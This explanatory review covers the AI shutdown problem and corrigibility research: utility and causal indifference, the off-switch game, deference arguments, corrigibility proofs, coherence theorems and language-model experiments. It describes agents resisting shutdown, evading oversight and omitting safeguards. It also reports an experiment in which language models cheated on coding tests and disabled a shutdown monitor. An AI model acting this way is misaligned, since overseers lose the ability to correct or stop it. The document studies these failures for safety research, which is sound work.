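The payment could instead adjust itself. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. The detonator gives the AI a reason to take control of it, so Armstrong asked what would happen if the AI were indifferent to the explosion. The version that Soares and colleagues analyse adds a correction, *f*, to the shutdown function:

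$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f(a) & \text{if somebody presses it} \end{cases}$$

$$f(a) = \mathbf{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a] - \mathbf{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a]$$

Here *a* is what the agent does before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button. The correction *f* is the utility the agent expects without a press, minus what it expects from the shutdown function after one. Suppose *U*<sub>S</sub> is 0 if everything stops and −1,000 if anything keeps running. If the agent expects 6 from a normal future and 0 from *U*<sub>S</sub> after a press, *f* is 6. If the normal future improves to 9, *f* rises to 9. The agent expects the same total utility whether or not someone presses the button, so it won't give up even 0.01 to change the chance of a press. Once someone has pressed the button, no later action can change *f*, so the agent maximises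 *U*<sub>S</sub> and stops.

The effect of compensation depends on when the agent's expected utility is measured. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that sets compensation equal to the utility the agent expects once it has reached a state where the button can be pressed. Suppose the button is pressed only during inspections, which slow the factory so much that the agent's expected utility drops from 6 to 4. Compensation of 4 removes any reason to resist the button during an inspection, but the agent would still give up as much as 2 to avoid being inspected.

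Even the better version has a serious flaw. Before a press, the agent behaves exactly like a paperclip maximiser that is certain nobody will ever press the button, so it has no reason to prepare for a press. *AGI Safety Literature Review* lists this sort of ignorance as a separate approach to corrigibility, but adds that Armstrong showed the two to be equivalent in a certain sense. Suppose the agent is writing software for the factory's heavy machinery, and making the machinery obey the button would reduce its utility by 0.01. The agent leaves that feature out. If someone presses the button and the machinery keeps running, *U*<sub>S</sub> will be −1,000, but *f* will be 1,006, so the agent expects *f* to offset the failure in full. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the gain from omitting the feature and however bad the failure.

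The first requirement in Arbital's *Utility indifference* is that the agent should want to preserve the switch even when it can modify itself. This design doesn't meet it. The agent would accept a successor that obeys the button if doing so took no extra effort, so its shutdown behaviour is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable.

The agent can also gain by "managing the news". Suppose it must keep whichever machine it buys, so the dependable one is worth 6 and the risky one is worth 10 or 1 with equal chance. If the agent arranges for someone to press the button whenever the risky machine turns out to be faulty, the machine is perfect whenever nobody presses. The formula counts only those cases and gives the plan a value of 10, so the agent would buy the risky machine and have itself shut down half the time.

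Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might fix this second problem. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, developed a version called causal indifference. The agent picks the policy with the highest value of

$$\mathbf{E}[U_N \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{no press})] + \mathbf{E}[U_S \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{press})]$$

The "do" means that the calculation sets the button from outside, regardless of anything the agent has arranged.

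| Choice | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery that obeys the button | 5.99 | 5.99 + 0 = 5.99 |
| Machinery that ignores it | 6 | 6 − 1,000 = −994 |
| Dependable machine | 6 | 6 + 0 = 6 |
| Risky machine, with a press if it is faulty | 10 | 5.5 + 0 = 5.5 |

Causal indifference gives the intended answer in both cases. The agent gets no compensation for machinery that fails to stop, and it can't improve its chances by having someone press the button. Carey and Everitt prove that, with a large enough penalty for failing to stop, the method produces an agent that people can safely instruct to shut down. They assume that an obedient policy exists, that stopping is not harmful on average, and that the people in charge will ask for a shutdown whenever it would be better. The last assumption depends on the agent leaving those people informed enough to know when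 to ask, which the formula doesn't ensure.

The designers also have to write *U*<sub>S</sub>. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if someone presses the button when it is halfway through constructing a building. Stopping the machinery at once might endanger people nearby. Dismantling the work could take days, and part of the agent would have to stay on until it was done.

### An agent that doesn't know its goal

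Programmers want a button because they may have got the goal wrong, so perhaps the agent should also be unsure about the goal. In an assistance game, the agent's fixed goal is to maximise a person's utility function, which it doesn't know and has to infer from what the person does. Learning that the person wants staples changes the agent's beliefs but not its goal, so it has no reason to delete the learning code. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) notes that this kind of learning allows some corrections without having to overcome the agent's incentive to protect its normal function.

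Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied the idea to shutdown in 2017, in what they called the off-switch game. The agent has an action in mind whose value to the owner, *V*, is uncertain. It can act, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait and let the owner decide. If she knows *V* and decides correctly, waiting is at least as good as either alternative:

$$\mathbf{E}[\max(V, 0)] \ \geq\ \max(\mathbf{E}[V],\, 0)$$

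Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that rearranging the production line would be worth 3 to the owner and a 40 percent chance that it would be worth −2. Acting at once has an expected value of 1.8 − 0.8 = 1. Waiting for the owner's decision has an expected value of 1.8, because she will veto the rearrangement if it would be bad for her. If she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting is worth 1.8 − 2.6*e*, which is better than acting at once as long as *e* is below about 31 percent.

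The agent benefits from waiting only because the owner knows something it doesn't. If the agent became certain that the change was worth 3, acting would be worth 3 and waiting would be worth 3 − 3*e*, so the agent would stop asking an owner who ever made mistakes.

### Deference that ends

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. Suppose the agent thinks that the owner wants paperclips, staples or pins, each with probability one third. It is making paperclips when the programmers walk towards the shutdown button. It concludes that paperclips were wrong, and is left with staples and pins at even odds. Write *U*<sub>2</sub> and *U*<sub>3</sub> for the two remaining utility functions, *m* for the best compromise the agent can make between them, and *v*<sub>2</sub> and *v*<sub>3</sub> for what people would achieve without the agent if they wanted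 staples or pins. The agent prefers shutting down to making the compromise when

$$\tfrac12 U_2(m) + \tfrac12 U_3(m) \ <\ \tfrac12 U_2(v_2) + \tfrac12 U_3(v_3)$$

If the agent divides the factory equally, it makes half the usual amount of the right product, which is worth 3. If people could make 0.4 a day of the right product without the agent's help, which is worth 4, the agent should let them shut it down, even though they run the factory less well than it does.

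But the agent can also stay on, find out which product the owner wants, and then make it. If finding out takes one idle day, this option is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, which is more than the 4 it gets from shutting down. The agent would rather shut down only if finding out took four days or more.

If the owner does want staples or pins, she is better off too, since she gets 5.4 instead of 4. The danger is that she wants something the programmers left off the list, such as a clean river. The agent will then settle on whichever listed product best fits the evidence and have no further reason to defer. Arbital argues that an agent able to foresee the conclusion its learning will reach will already act as if it had reached it. The agent will also resist changes to the list, just as it would resist changes to a fixed utility function.

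One attempted fix is to make the agent believe it can't learn which goal is right. But the agent defers to people only because it expects their behaviour to fit the true goal, and if their behaviour does fit, the agent can learn the goal by watching them. An agent with nothing left to learn would average over the remaining possible goals and treat that average as a fixed goal.

Stuart Russell, whose research group at Berkeley developed assistance games, replied to this argument in an exchange with Yudkowsky published in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He objected that an agent could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. He argued that an agent that considered a wide range of possible goals would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. If observing might do harm, the agent would have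 a reason to ask about that too. And if one of those goals differed from the true one by only 0.1 percent, people would still get 99.9 percent of the possible value, probably far more than they could achieve alone.

Yudkowsky replied that the agent stops asking once the drawbacks of gathering more evidence outweigh the benefits, even if it is still uncertain. He expected any learning rule that people now know how to write to end up far from human values. He thought a perfect rule would remove the need to correct the agent but still wouldn't make it possible for people to correct it.

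They disagree mainly about whether the agent can end up with a wrong model that no further evidence would correct. Russell's 99.9 percent is a measure of how good the outcome is, and a utility function that looks nearly right can still lead to a much worse outcome. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that deleting one term from a utility function can push whatever that term measured to its lowest possible level. Yudkowsky's argument, however, does not affect the off-switch result for an agent that still has something to learn from its owner and can learn it only by asking.

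### Proofs of corrigibility since 2025

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that no agent maximising the discounted sum of a single reward can meet all five conditions from 2015 in every environment where it can switch itself off, replace its rewards with a large constant, or earn reward from catastrophes. Part of the proof doesn't apply to a realistic agent, because it counts the replaced rewards as real gains, as a hedonistic agent would. The part about shutdown still applies, because any such agent avoids shutdown whenever carrying on has a higher expected total.

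Nayebi's alternative adds up five separate scores with decreasing weights:

$$U = \alpha_1 U_1 + \alpha_2 U_2 + \alpha_3 U_3 + \alpha_4 U_4 + \alpha_5 U_5$$

The five terms reward, from highest weight to lowest, waiting for approval, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights must be far enough apart that gains on lower terms can't outweigh the penalty for disobedience. Suppose they are 8, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the task score runs from −1 to 1. Waiting for approval scores +1 and acting without it −1, a difference of 16 after weighting. Truthfulness, caution and the task together can offset at most 13. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the off-switch alone, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects, and only then pursues the task.

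The theorem for many rounds is much weaker. An agent that looks ahead might disobey today for the sake of later rewards, so each safety margin has to exceed

$$\frac{2\,B_{\max}\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

where *B*<sub>max</sub> is the sum of the weights, with the last one multiplied by the largest possible task score. In the example, *B*<sub>max</sub> is 21 and the margin for obedience is 16 − 13 = 3. With the clip-making agent's discount factor of 0.9, the margin would have to exceed 378. Larger weights don't help, because they raise *B*<sub>max</sub> as well. The stated conditions can hold together only if γ is below one eleventh, which describes an agent that hardly cares about tomorrow. The theorem's limit on the chance of a violation also grows more than elevenfold with every extra round, so after ten rounds even tiny errors in the scores or the planning could make it meaningless.

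Nayebi assumes that every successor the first agent creates inherits the same five scores. The limit on general tests that Gumbau Mezquita described applies to a successor that someone has tampered with, though Nayebi shows that checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) takes almost the opposite approach and makes shutdown the AI's goal. The AI runs inside two boxes. Once it can break out of the inner box, it can press its own shutdown button, which should happen before it can break out of the outer one. An informal theorem states that people following this plan will never create an AI with dangerous capabilities. The theorem assumes that an AI can escape the inner box at a capability level below any dangerous one, and that capabilities don't jump past that level. It also assumes that the AI presses the button as soon as it can, and that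 people don't push ahead afterward.

Such an AI deliberately violates the condition that an agent shouldn't cause its own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops that condition on the grounds that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, claims a method that makes nearly any goal corrigible without making the agent worse at pursuing it. The agent first gets the ability to refuse any update for free, so it has no reason to pay for other ways of preventing one. It then gets a new reward for each action, equal to the total it would expect under the original goal *if it refused all updates*, plus a small bonus, δ, for accepting them:

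$$R(s, a, i) = Q(s, a, \text{refuse}) + \delta \cdot [\,i = \text{accept}\,]$$

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is the action, *i* is the decision to refuse or accept, and *Q* is the expected total under the original goal. The new discount factor is 0, so the agent maximizes only the reward for its present action. It can still plan ahead because *Q* already includes expected future rewards.

Suppose the programmers are about to replace the paperclip goal, and some action would stop them at a cost of 0.1. With δ at 0.01, the scores are

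| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Work normally and refuse | 6 | 6 |
| Work normally and accept | 1.05 | 6.01 |
| Stop the programmers and refuse | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Stop the programmers and accept | 5.9 | 5.91 |

Both agents work normally, but the original agent refuses and the transformed agent accepts. Like utility indifference, the new reward credits the agent with a future it may not get.

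Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and that the agent does as well as before until someone requests an update. The original goal must not place value on which goal the agent has, and the performance result assumes that an action has the same effects whichever goal the agent is pursuing. Refusal must also require the smallest sacrifice of any way to prevent an update, since the agent isn't discouraged from using another method that requires none. Hudson also proves that the agent has no incentive to tamper with its goal, because it receives each reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out.

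To cover successors, Hudson adds a penalty, larger than any possible gain, for creating an agent that isn't itself corrigible. The proof assumes a known list of the actions that create such agents, but Hudson doesn't fully define what belongs on the list. The difficulty is similar to defining "search" for the agent with the capped loop.

Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, using instructions alone. The models were given coding tests they could pass only by cheating, and were told that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them. When they were also told that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 percent of the time. With the transformed goal, they disabled it 1 percent of the time, though they cheated as often as before. These were trained models responding to a prompt, so the result is weak evidence about how a hand-coded agent would behave.

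Here, a goal is interruptible if it is corrigible and the chance that an update will cut an action short never changes which action is best. Hudson proves that if the agent can always make an update more likely without changing much else, then under every interruptible goal an action's score depends only on the action and the situation in which the agent takes it, not on what happens afterwards. The clip-making agent scores its actions entirely by what happens afterwards, so under that condition its goal is not interruptible.

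## Whether agents built differently become like this one

The agent removes safeguards because it maximises a utility function that doesn't value them. Designers could try to avoid this by building a different kind of agent, such as one that learns its preferences from experience and has no written utility function. But an agent that can rewrite itself may not stay as its designers made it. Omohundro and Yudkowsky helped popularise the argument that any sufficiently capable agent will come to behave like an expected-utility maximiser, because every other way of choosing wastes something the agent wants.

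### The money pump

Suppose a factory agent has no utility function, only preferences between three presses. It prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it will pay 10 paperclips to swap any press for one it prefers. It owns press A. A trader offers it C for A, then B for C, then A for B. The agent pays each time and ends up with the press it started with, 30 clips poorer. After a hundred rounds it has lost 3,000 clips. The clip-making agent can't lose clips this way, because it gives each press a number and prefers the press with the higher number, so it can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

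An agent that looks ahead can avoid this version. It sees that the full round would leave it with A, which it likes less than C, so it stops after the first swap. Gustafsson (2022) therefore sets a stricter standard in *Money-Pump Arguments*, under which the agent must pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance which decisions it would face.

A different series of offers meets that standard. The agent can pay 10 clips for press A now. If it declines, it can have B for free. If it declines again, it can choose between A and C, also for free. It would choose C at the last step, and it prefers B to C, so it would take B at the second step. Its first choice is therefore between A for 10 clips and B for free. It pays for A, even though it could have had A for free by declining twice and then choosing A.

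The general argument is that a similar money pump exists for violations of each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. A capable agent wouldn't let itself be exploited this way, so it would meet all four, and its choices would then fit some utility function.

### Whether avoiding the pump is worth it

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) rejects this argument. He finds no money pump against agents that violate continuity, the condition that rules out outcomes so bad that no chance of them is acceptable. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent risk of disaster, and just as much to avoid a 0.01 percent risk. The agent gets a lower risk of disaster for its penny, so the loss isn't guaranteed, though the payment may seem excessive.

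The other pumps may do little harm in practice. The trader has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and have the presses to sell. Someone determined to take advantage of the agent could also lie to it, threaten it or use better knowledge of the market, and coherent preferences don't protect against any of these. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles even when every member's preferences are coherent. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board will vote for X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Companies keep voting anyway, presumably because the cycles rarely do them much harm or because voting has other benefits.

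Bales also shows that an incoherent agent may have a reason not to build a coherent successor. Suppose the agent with the three presses considers a successor that ranks A above B and B above C, and so A above C. If that successor has press C, it will pay 10 clips to swap it for A. The present agent prefers C to A, so it expects the successor to pay for a worse press. Any other way of breaking the cycle also reverses or removes a preference the agent now has. Bales assumes that the agent cares about the outcome regardless of who brings it about.

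He concludes that pressure to be competent may push agents towards coherence, especially where exploitation is likely, but need not make them fully coherent. Knowing that an agent maximises some utility function would also reveal little by itself, since every policy maximises one.

A money-pumped agent may also not have lost anything by its own standards. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a crate of clips and $1, and also between the crate and $2. It will sell the crate for $1 and buy it back for $2. An observer sees a loss of $1, but the agent considered both trades fair. To the agent, then, having $1 less is as good as having $1 more, and the same could be true of anything else it prices in dollars. Such an agent has no more reason to become coherent than to become less so. People seem to become more coherent over time, but in an unfamiliar machine the pressure to do so might have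 to come from outside, such as from owners who replace machines that lose money.

### Preferences with gaps

Defenders of coherence usually cite theorems as well. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, reviewed these theorems and found that none states that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk a needless loss. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, identifies which preferences fit a utility function but doesn't cover losses. Only money-pump arguments connect such preferences to avoiding losses, and Thornley argues that they depend on doubtful assumptions.

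Thornley concentrates on completeness, the condition that the agent can compare any two options. Suppose a factory agent cares about both paperclips and the river but has no rate of exchange between them. Plan A makes 600 clips and pollutes the river, while Plan B makes 400 and leaves it clean. The agent prefers neither plan, and adding 10 clips to Plan A doesn't change that. If the agent were indifferent between the plans, the extra clips would make it prefer A. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. His own example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, which adding a dollar to the egg might not settle.

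A trader can try to pump this agent by offering it plan B in exchange for plan A, and then offering A back with 10 fewer clips in exchange for B. The agent has no objection to either swap, so it might end up with a worse version of the plan it started with. It can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up plan A, it would then refuse the worse version of A and keep plan B.

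Thornley proves that this rule protects the agent from every pump for completeness without making it act against its preferences. He assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which offers are coming and can predict its own later choices. Such an agent gives up plan A only if it can still reach an option that is not worse than A, so the rule always permits at least one option. That option cannot be worse than a forbidden one, because every forbidden option is worse than A and the permitted option would then be worse than A too.

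Gustafsson's money pumps for the other conditions assume completeness, so Thornley argues that they don't apply to an agent with preference gaps either. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works if the aim is only to predict behaviour. Once the agent has swapped A for B and refuses to swap B for a worse version of A, it acts much as it would if it valued B at least as highly as A. An observer might not be able to tell whether the agent has a utility function or has a preference gap and remembers its past choices.

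### A theorem about successors

Money-pump arguments require a trader to exploit the agent, but the forum post *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* derives the same conclusion from the agent's choice of successor. In an earlier discussion, someone had claimed that only behaviour consistent with optimising a goal can be reflectively stable. The post offers a theorem of this kind, which the earlier discussion lacked, as the person making the claim had admitted that it was "very much not a theorem".

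The paper calls an agent a consequentialist if its choice depends only on the ordered list of lotteries in front of it. An agent that always takes the first option qualifies, and so does the satisficer that takes the first option worth at least 0.5. In its model, a leader chooses a successor, chance then selects a situation, and the successor acts in it. The leader's choice doesn't affect the odds of each situation, so each candidate is a lottery on the leader's own list.

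The definition of stability covers everything the agent does, not only its goal. If at least one candidate would produce the same lottery as the leader in every possible situation, a reflectively stable leader must make a choice that gives the same overall lottery as appointing that candidate. By the theorem, when the number of outcomes is finite, a consequentialist is reflectively stable if and only if it maximises expected utility.

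The satisficer is an example of how the proof works. Suppose every day is either full or idle, so a lottery amounts to a chance of a full day. The satisficer has two candidate successors, and the one it chooses will face one of two lists, with equal odds.

| Lists the successor may face | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| (0.55, 0.6) or (0.6, 0.55) | Chooses like the satisficer: 0.55 or 0.6, average 0.575 | Takes 0.55 from both, average 0.55 |
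| (0.55, 0.6) or (0.55, 0.55) | Takes 0.6 from the first and 0.55 from the second, average 0.575 | Chooses like the satisficer: 0.55 from both, average 0.55 |

In both rows the leader is given the same list, 0.575 followed by 0.55. To be stable, it would have to choose the first candidate in the top row and the second in the bottom row, but it can't, because its choice depends only on the list. The satisficer takes the first candidate both times, so in the bottom row it appoints a successor that doesn't choose as it would.

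Someone can set this trap for any consequentialist that turns down a change in one situation and the exact reverse of that change in another. In the top row, the satisficer turns down a gain of 0.05 when faced with one list and a loss of 0.05 when faced with the other. To be safe from every such trap, an agent must always favour the same direction of change, and a utility function specifies such a direction. (The theorem's maximisers break ties with a second utility function, then a third, until one lottery is left.)

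The theorem's assumptions exclude more than they appear to. An agent that reads the code of its candidate successors and appoints the one that works as it does, whatever the lotteries, could be perfectly stable without maximising anything. It falls outside the theorem because its choice depends on more than the list of options. Thornley's rule also falls outside the theorem because it uses the agent's memory of what it has turned down. The assumption about the odds excludes cases where the choice of successor affects the situation the successor will face, such as when a predictor fills a crate after reading the agent's code, or when programmers shut down an agent whose goal they dislike. According to the post, the proof doesn't extend to infinitely many outcomes.

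The leader must also pass every possible test, whereas a real agent may face very few choices of successor. The theorem identifies which agents would stay as they are, but not what happens to the rest. An unstable agent might appoint another unstable agent, or never get the chance to appoint anyone. The post acknowledges that people rarely choose their successors. It suggests that choosing what to think about may work similarly, since a person's present thoughts influence how they act on the next piece of news, but lists several reasons why the comparison may fail.

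An agent with preferential gaps can still have reason to care how its successor chooses within those gaps. Suppose the successor will face one of two equally likely situations. In the first, it can make 100 extra clips or keep the river clean. In the second, it can make 300 extra clips or keep the river clean. A successor that makes the clips in the first situation and keeps the river clean in the second gives an even chance of 100 extra clips or a clean river. A successor that keeps the river clean in the first and makes the clips in the second gives an even chance of 300 extra clips or a clean river. The present agent clearly prefers the second successor, even though it has no preference between the options within either situation.

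Thornley's rule doesn't help here, because each successor faces only one situation and hasn't turned anything down. Any fixed rate of exchange between clips and clean rivers would avoid the bad combination, so the agent has a reason to appoint a successor that has such a rate, or at least follows a plan consistent with one.

### Whether capable minds have a separate, fixed goal

A coherent agent's goals could still change over time. The blogger nostalgebraist raised this in *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, a post about the common picture of a general AI as a collection of skills controlled by a single goal. In this picture, each skill may have its own aim, such as winning at chess, but nothing the system learns can change the main goal. The clip-making agent has exactly this structure, because nothing its world-model learns about rivers can affect its utility function.

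Humans' goals change, and they often welcome the change. They also became far more capable than other apes without a fixed goal governing their behavior. An agent already governed by a fixed goal will protect it, but nostalgebraist points out that this doesn't explain why that structure would arise.

A follow-up, *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (nostalgebraist, 2022), calls such agents "wrapper-minds". It contrasts them with a child whose values mature along with their understanding, and who may love spaceships at eight, astronautical engineering at eighteen and the theory of spin glasses at thirty. A wrapper-mind would gain the thirty-year-old's abilities and use them to serve the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship. It might recognise that the idea was confused and still have no wish to improve it. The post also mentions AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its builders put a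 neural network inside a search aimed at winning, but the network plays quite well without the search.

*Contra "Strong Coherence"*, by a forum user called DragonGod, suggests that maximising one fixed utility function may be unnatural for intelligence. Evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but it produced fear, play and friendship, which animals value for their own sake. DragonGod describes such values as context-dependent influences on decisions, not as quantities to maximise. DragonGod calls the post low-confidence speculation and asks for experiments on whether more training makes systems more coherent.

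People on the other side mostly agree that the first capable AIs won't have a neat, separate goal. *What I mean by alignment is in large part about making* predicts that the first minds people build will be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess". The dispute is about what such a mess turns into. Answering nostalgebraist's question, one writer argues that unstable goals tend to become more stable over time, because agents with stable goals are better at getting what they want. The writer's example is Alice, who becomes a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice wants to chain up the werewolf or cure herself. The two could also agree to become a single agent with a compromise goal and stop undoing each other's work.

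Suppose a factory agent wants paperclips one day and staples the next. Changing the machinery over every morning reduces a day's output from 0.6 to 0.4, so the agent makes an average of 0.2 of each product a day. If it permanently split the line between the two, it would make 0.3 of each. Both versions of the agent would therefore approve a successor that always values both products, though each would prefer a successor that has only its own goal.

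Vladimir Nesov, commenting on nostalgebraist's post, suggests that agents with changeable values might stay as they are and still build a fixed-goal optimiser to manage the world efficiently. By the definition used here, that optimiser is a successor even if the first agents never alter themselves. A commenter on DragonGod's post argues that building one is always possible in principle, since anyone can put a mind inside a loop that evaluates its plans. DragonGod replies that nobody knows how to design a competent utility maximiser, because people can produce sophisticated systems only through training or similar searches.

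The comments on *In defense of wrapper minds* debate whether training itself creates the structure. One side argues that no fixed set of habits is enough in a sufficiently varied environment, so training has to build a component that invents new habits, and will aim it at whatever the training rewards. The other side accepts that such a component will appear but sees no reason for it to control the agent. The agent could use it when needed, for whatever goal the agent had at the time. Evolution produced human planning in this way, yet people don't generally plan to maximise their number of descendants.

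One commenter in the discussion with DragonGod expects agents to resolve the value conflicts they care most about, so that one value stops undermining another, but doesn't expect them to become maximisers in every situation. To do that, they would have to rewrite themselves in ways their present values reject. Bales's agent with the three presses had a similar reason not to break its cycle.

Quintin Pope, who shares many of nostalgebraist's doubts, argues in his answer that a mind with many values should still settle on a joint policy under which no value could be better satisfied without another being less satisfied. Such a mind would act as though it had a utility function. This policy resembles the agreement between Alice and the werewolf, so the dispute is partly about how narrow the resulting goal would be and whether it would keep changing.

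However, an agent whose goal can change isn't necessarily open to persuasion. In a comment on the wrapper-mind post, Donald Hobson describes a paperclip maximiser that switches to staples if it ever sees a walrus wearing a hat. Its programmers could no more reason with it than with an ordinary paperclip maximiser.

### Learning the utility function

Training could also produce an agent with the clip-making agent's search and decision rule but a learned utility function. The programmers would provide examples of outcomes with scores instead of a formula, and a learning program would work out how to score the rest. The programmers would not have to describe every outcome in advance, and they could retrain the function on the same examples if the agent adopted a new world-model.

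A learned function typically spreads its goal over many numbers, so a small fault in one of them may matter less than a single wrong symbol in a formula. But a mistake in the training process can affect the whole goal. One bug flipped the sign of the learned reward for OpenAI's text generator, which then pursued the reverse of its intended goal.

A more effective search is also more likely to find outcomes that the learned function overrates. Suppose the function is nearly right about ordinary plans, but one plan in 10,000 is strange enough to score 1 while making nothing. An agent that considers ten randomly chosen plans will come across such a plan about once in a thousand searches. An agent that considers 100,000 will almost certainly find at least one and choose it. The better search makes the function's errors more dangerous, even though the function is just as accurate as before.

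An agent with a badly learned utility function might pursue a bizarre goal very competently, because choosing the action with the highest expected utility is coherent whatever the function. This is a reason to doubt the view, held by some people, that random errors in the function would limit the damage by making the agent behave erratically and achieve little.

How much a learning error matters is also disputed. Pope thinks values are less fragile than people assume, since an AI's values could overlap with human ones and a partial match would still be worth something. nostalgebraist replies, in effect, that a powerful optimiser that mostly shares someone's preferences will push everything outside the shared preferences to an extreme.

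In the example of the factory that divided its electricity between paperclips and cleaning, halving the weight on cleaning did little harm, but leaving cleaning out did far more. A learned utility function may therefore be fairly safe if its weights are slightly wrong, but as dangerous as a badly hand-coded one if it omits something altogether.

Learning doesn't settle whether the goal is reflectively stable. While ordinary training lasts, it can change the learned function, and with it the goal, whether or not the agent would approve. If the agent comes to understand the training process and can influence it, it will evaluate the next update as it would any other rewrite. Everitt and colleagues' worry that a realistic agent may delete its own learning code then applies to a learned function too. Training may also have given the agent a goal other than the intended one. As one participant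 in the debate on training notes, an agent could know exactly what its trainers reward, care about something else, and use that knowledge to avoid further updates.

### Evidence from language models

Language models have no written utility function, and people can ask them about their preferences. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) considered the possibility that a model behaves well only because it never examines its highest-level goals. To carry out long tasks, a model has to notice when a plan is failing and return to the plan's purpose. A model that became good at this might eventually reconsider its main goal too, and drop it if it wasn't reflectively stable. The researchers therefore tested whether models reconsider plans at the right moment and whether they would change their preferences after examining them.

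In one experiment, the models had to try solving quadratic equations by factoring and switch to the quadratic formula only if necessary. The researchers stopped each attempt at regular intervals and asked whether the model should change its approach. GPT-4 became noticeably more likely to say yes just before it switched. GPT-3.5-turbo, a weaker model, showed no such pattern. However, different wordings of the question gave significantly different answers, and the researchers had no good way to choose between them.

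A second experiment used three levers with average payouts of 50, 100 and 150. GPT-3.5-turbo was the worst at finding the best lever. No version of GPT-4 was consistently better than the others, and no model chose the best lever nearly every time.

The experiment on preferences used Dominion, a card game in which players build a deck. The researchers drew six cards at random, described a state of the game and asked the model to choose between every pair. They then searched the answers for cycles and asked the model whether it wanted to change its preferences to remove each one. They repeated this with 50 sets of cards and six versions of the question about changing preferences, some about keeping the cycle and others about removing it. To check basic competence, they also gave the models four pairs in which one card was strictly better. In 100 trials of each pair, GPT-4 never chose wrongly,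 and GPT-3.5-turbo was wrong 11 times, all on the same pair.

GPT-4 had far fewer preference cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. It also chose to remove its cycles 100 percent of the time with every version of the question, which GPT-3.5-turbo did not always do. Taken at face value, GPT-4's cyclic preferences weren't reflectively stable, because it approved of a version of itself without them.

But the model only answered a question. It didn't rewrite anything or choose between successors whose behaviour it had to predict. The cards are also only a means of winning, so a player who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has probably misjudged how useful one of them is, and can correct this without changing what they ultimately want. Bales's objection concerns an agent that cares about the three options for their own sake, so the experiment doesn't test it.

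Lucassen and colleagues interpret the smaller number of cycles in two ways. More capable models may be approaching a stable set of preferences that still lets people correct them, or the kind of coherence that makes an agent resist correction. The data fit both interpretations, and they can't establish a trend because they come from only two models, which far more capable ones have since surpassed.

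Hudson's experiment, in which language models often disabled a monitor that could shut them down, came closer to testing resistance. But the models may have disabled it only to finish their task. To test reflective stability directly, researchers would have to let a model choose its own replacement from several candidates, at least one of which kept the model's goal without being worse in other ways. The model would also need enough information to predict how each candidate would behave. Even then, a model might always choose a candidate that kept the goal because it had learned that this was the expected answer. Researchers would therefore need to vary what the model believed about who was watching and whether its choice would take effect.
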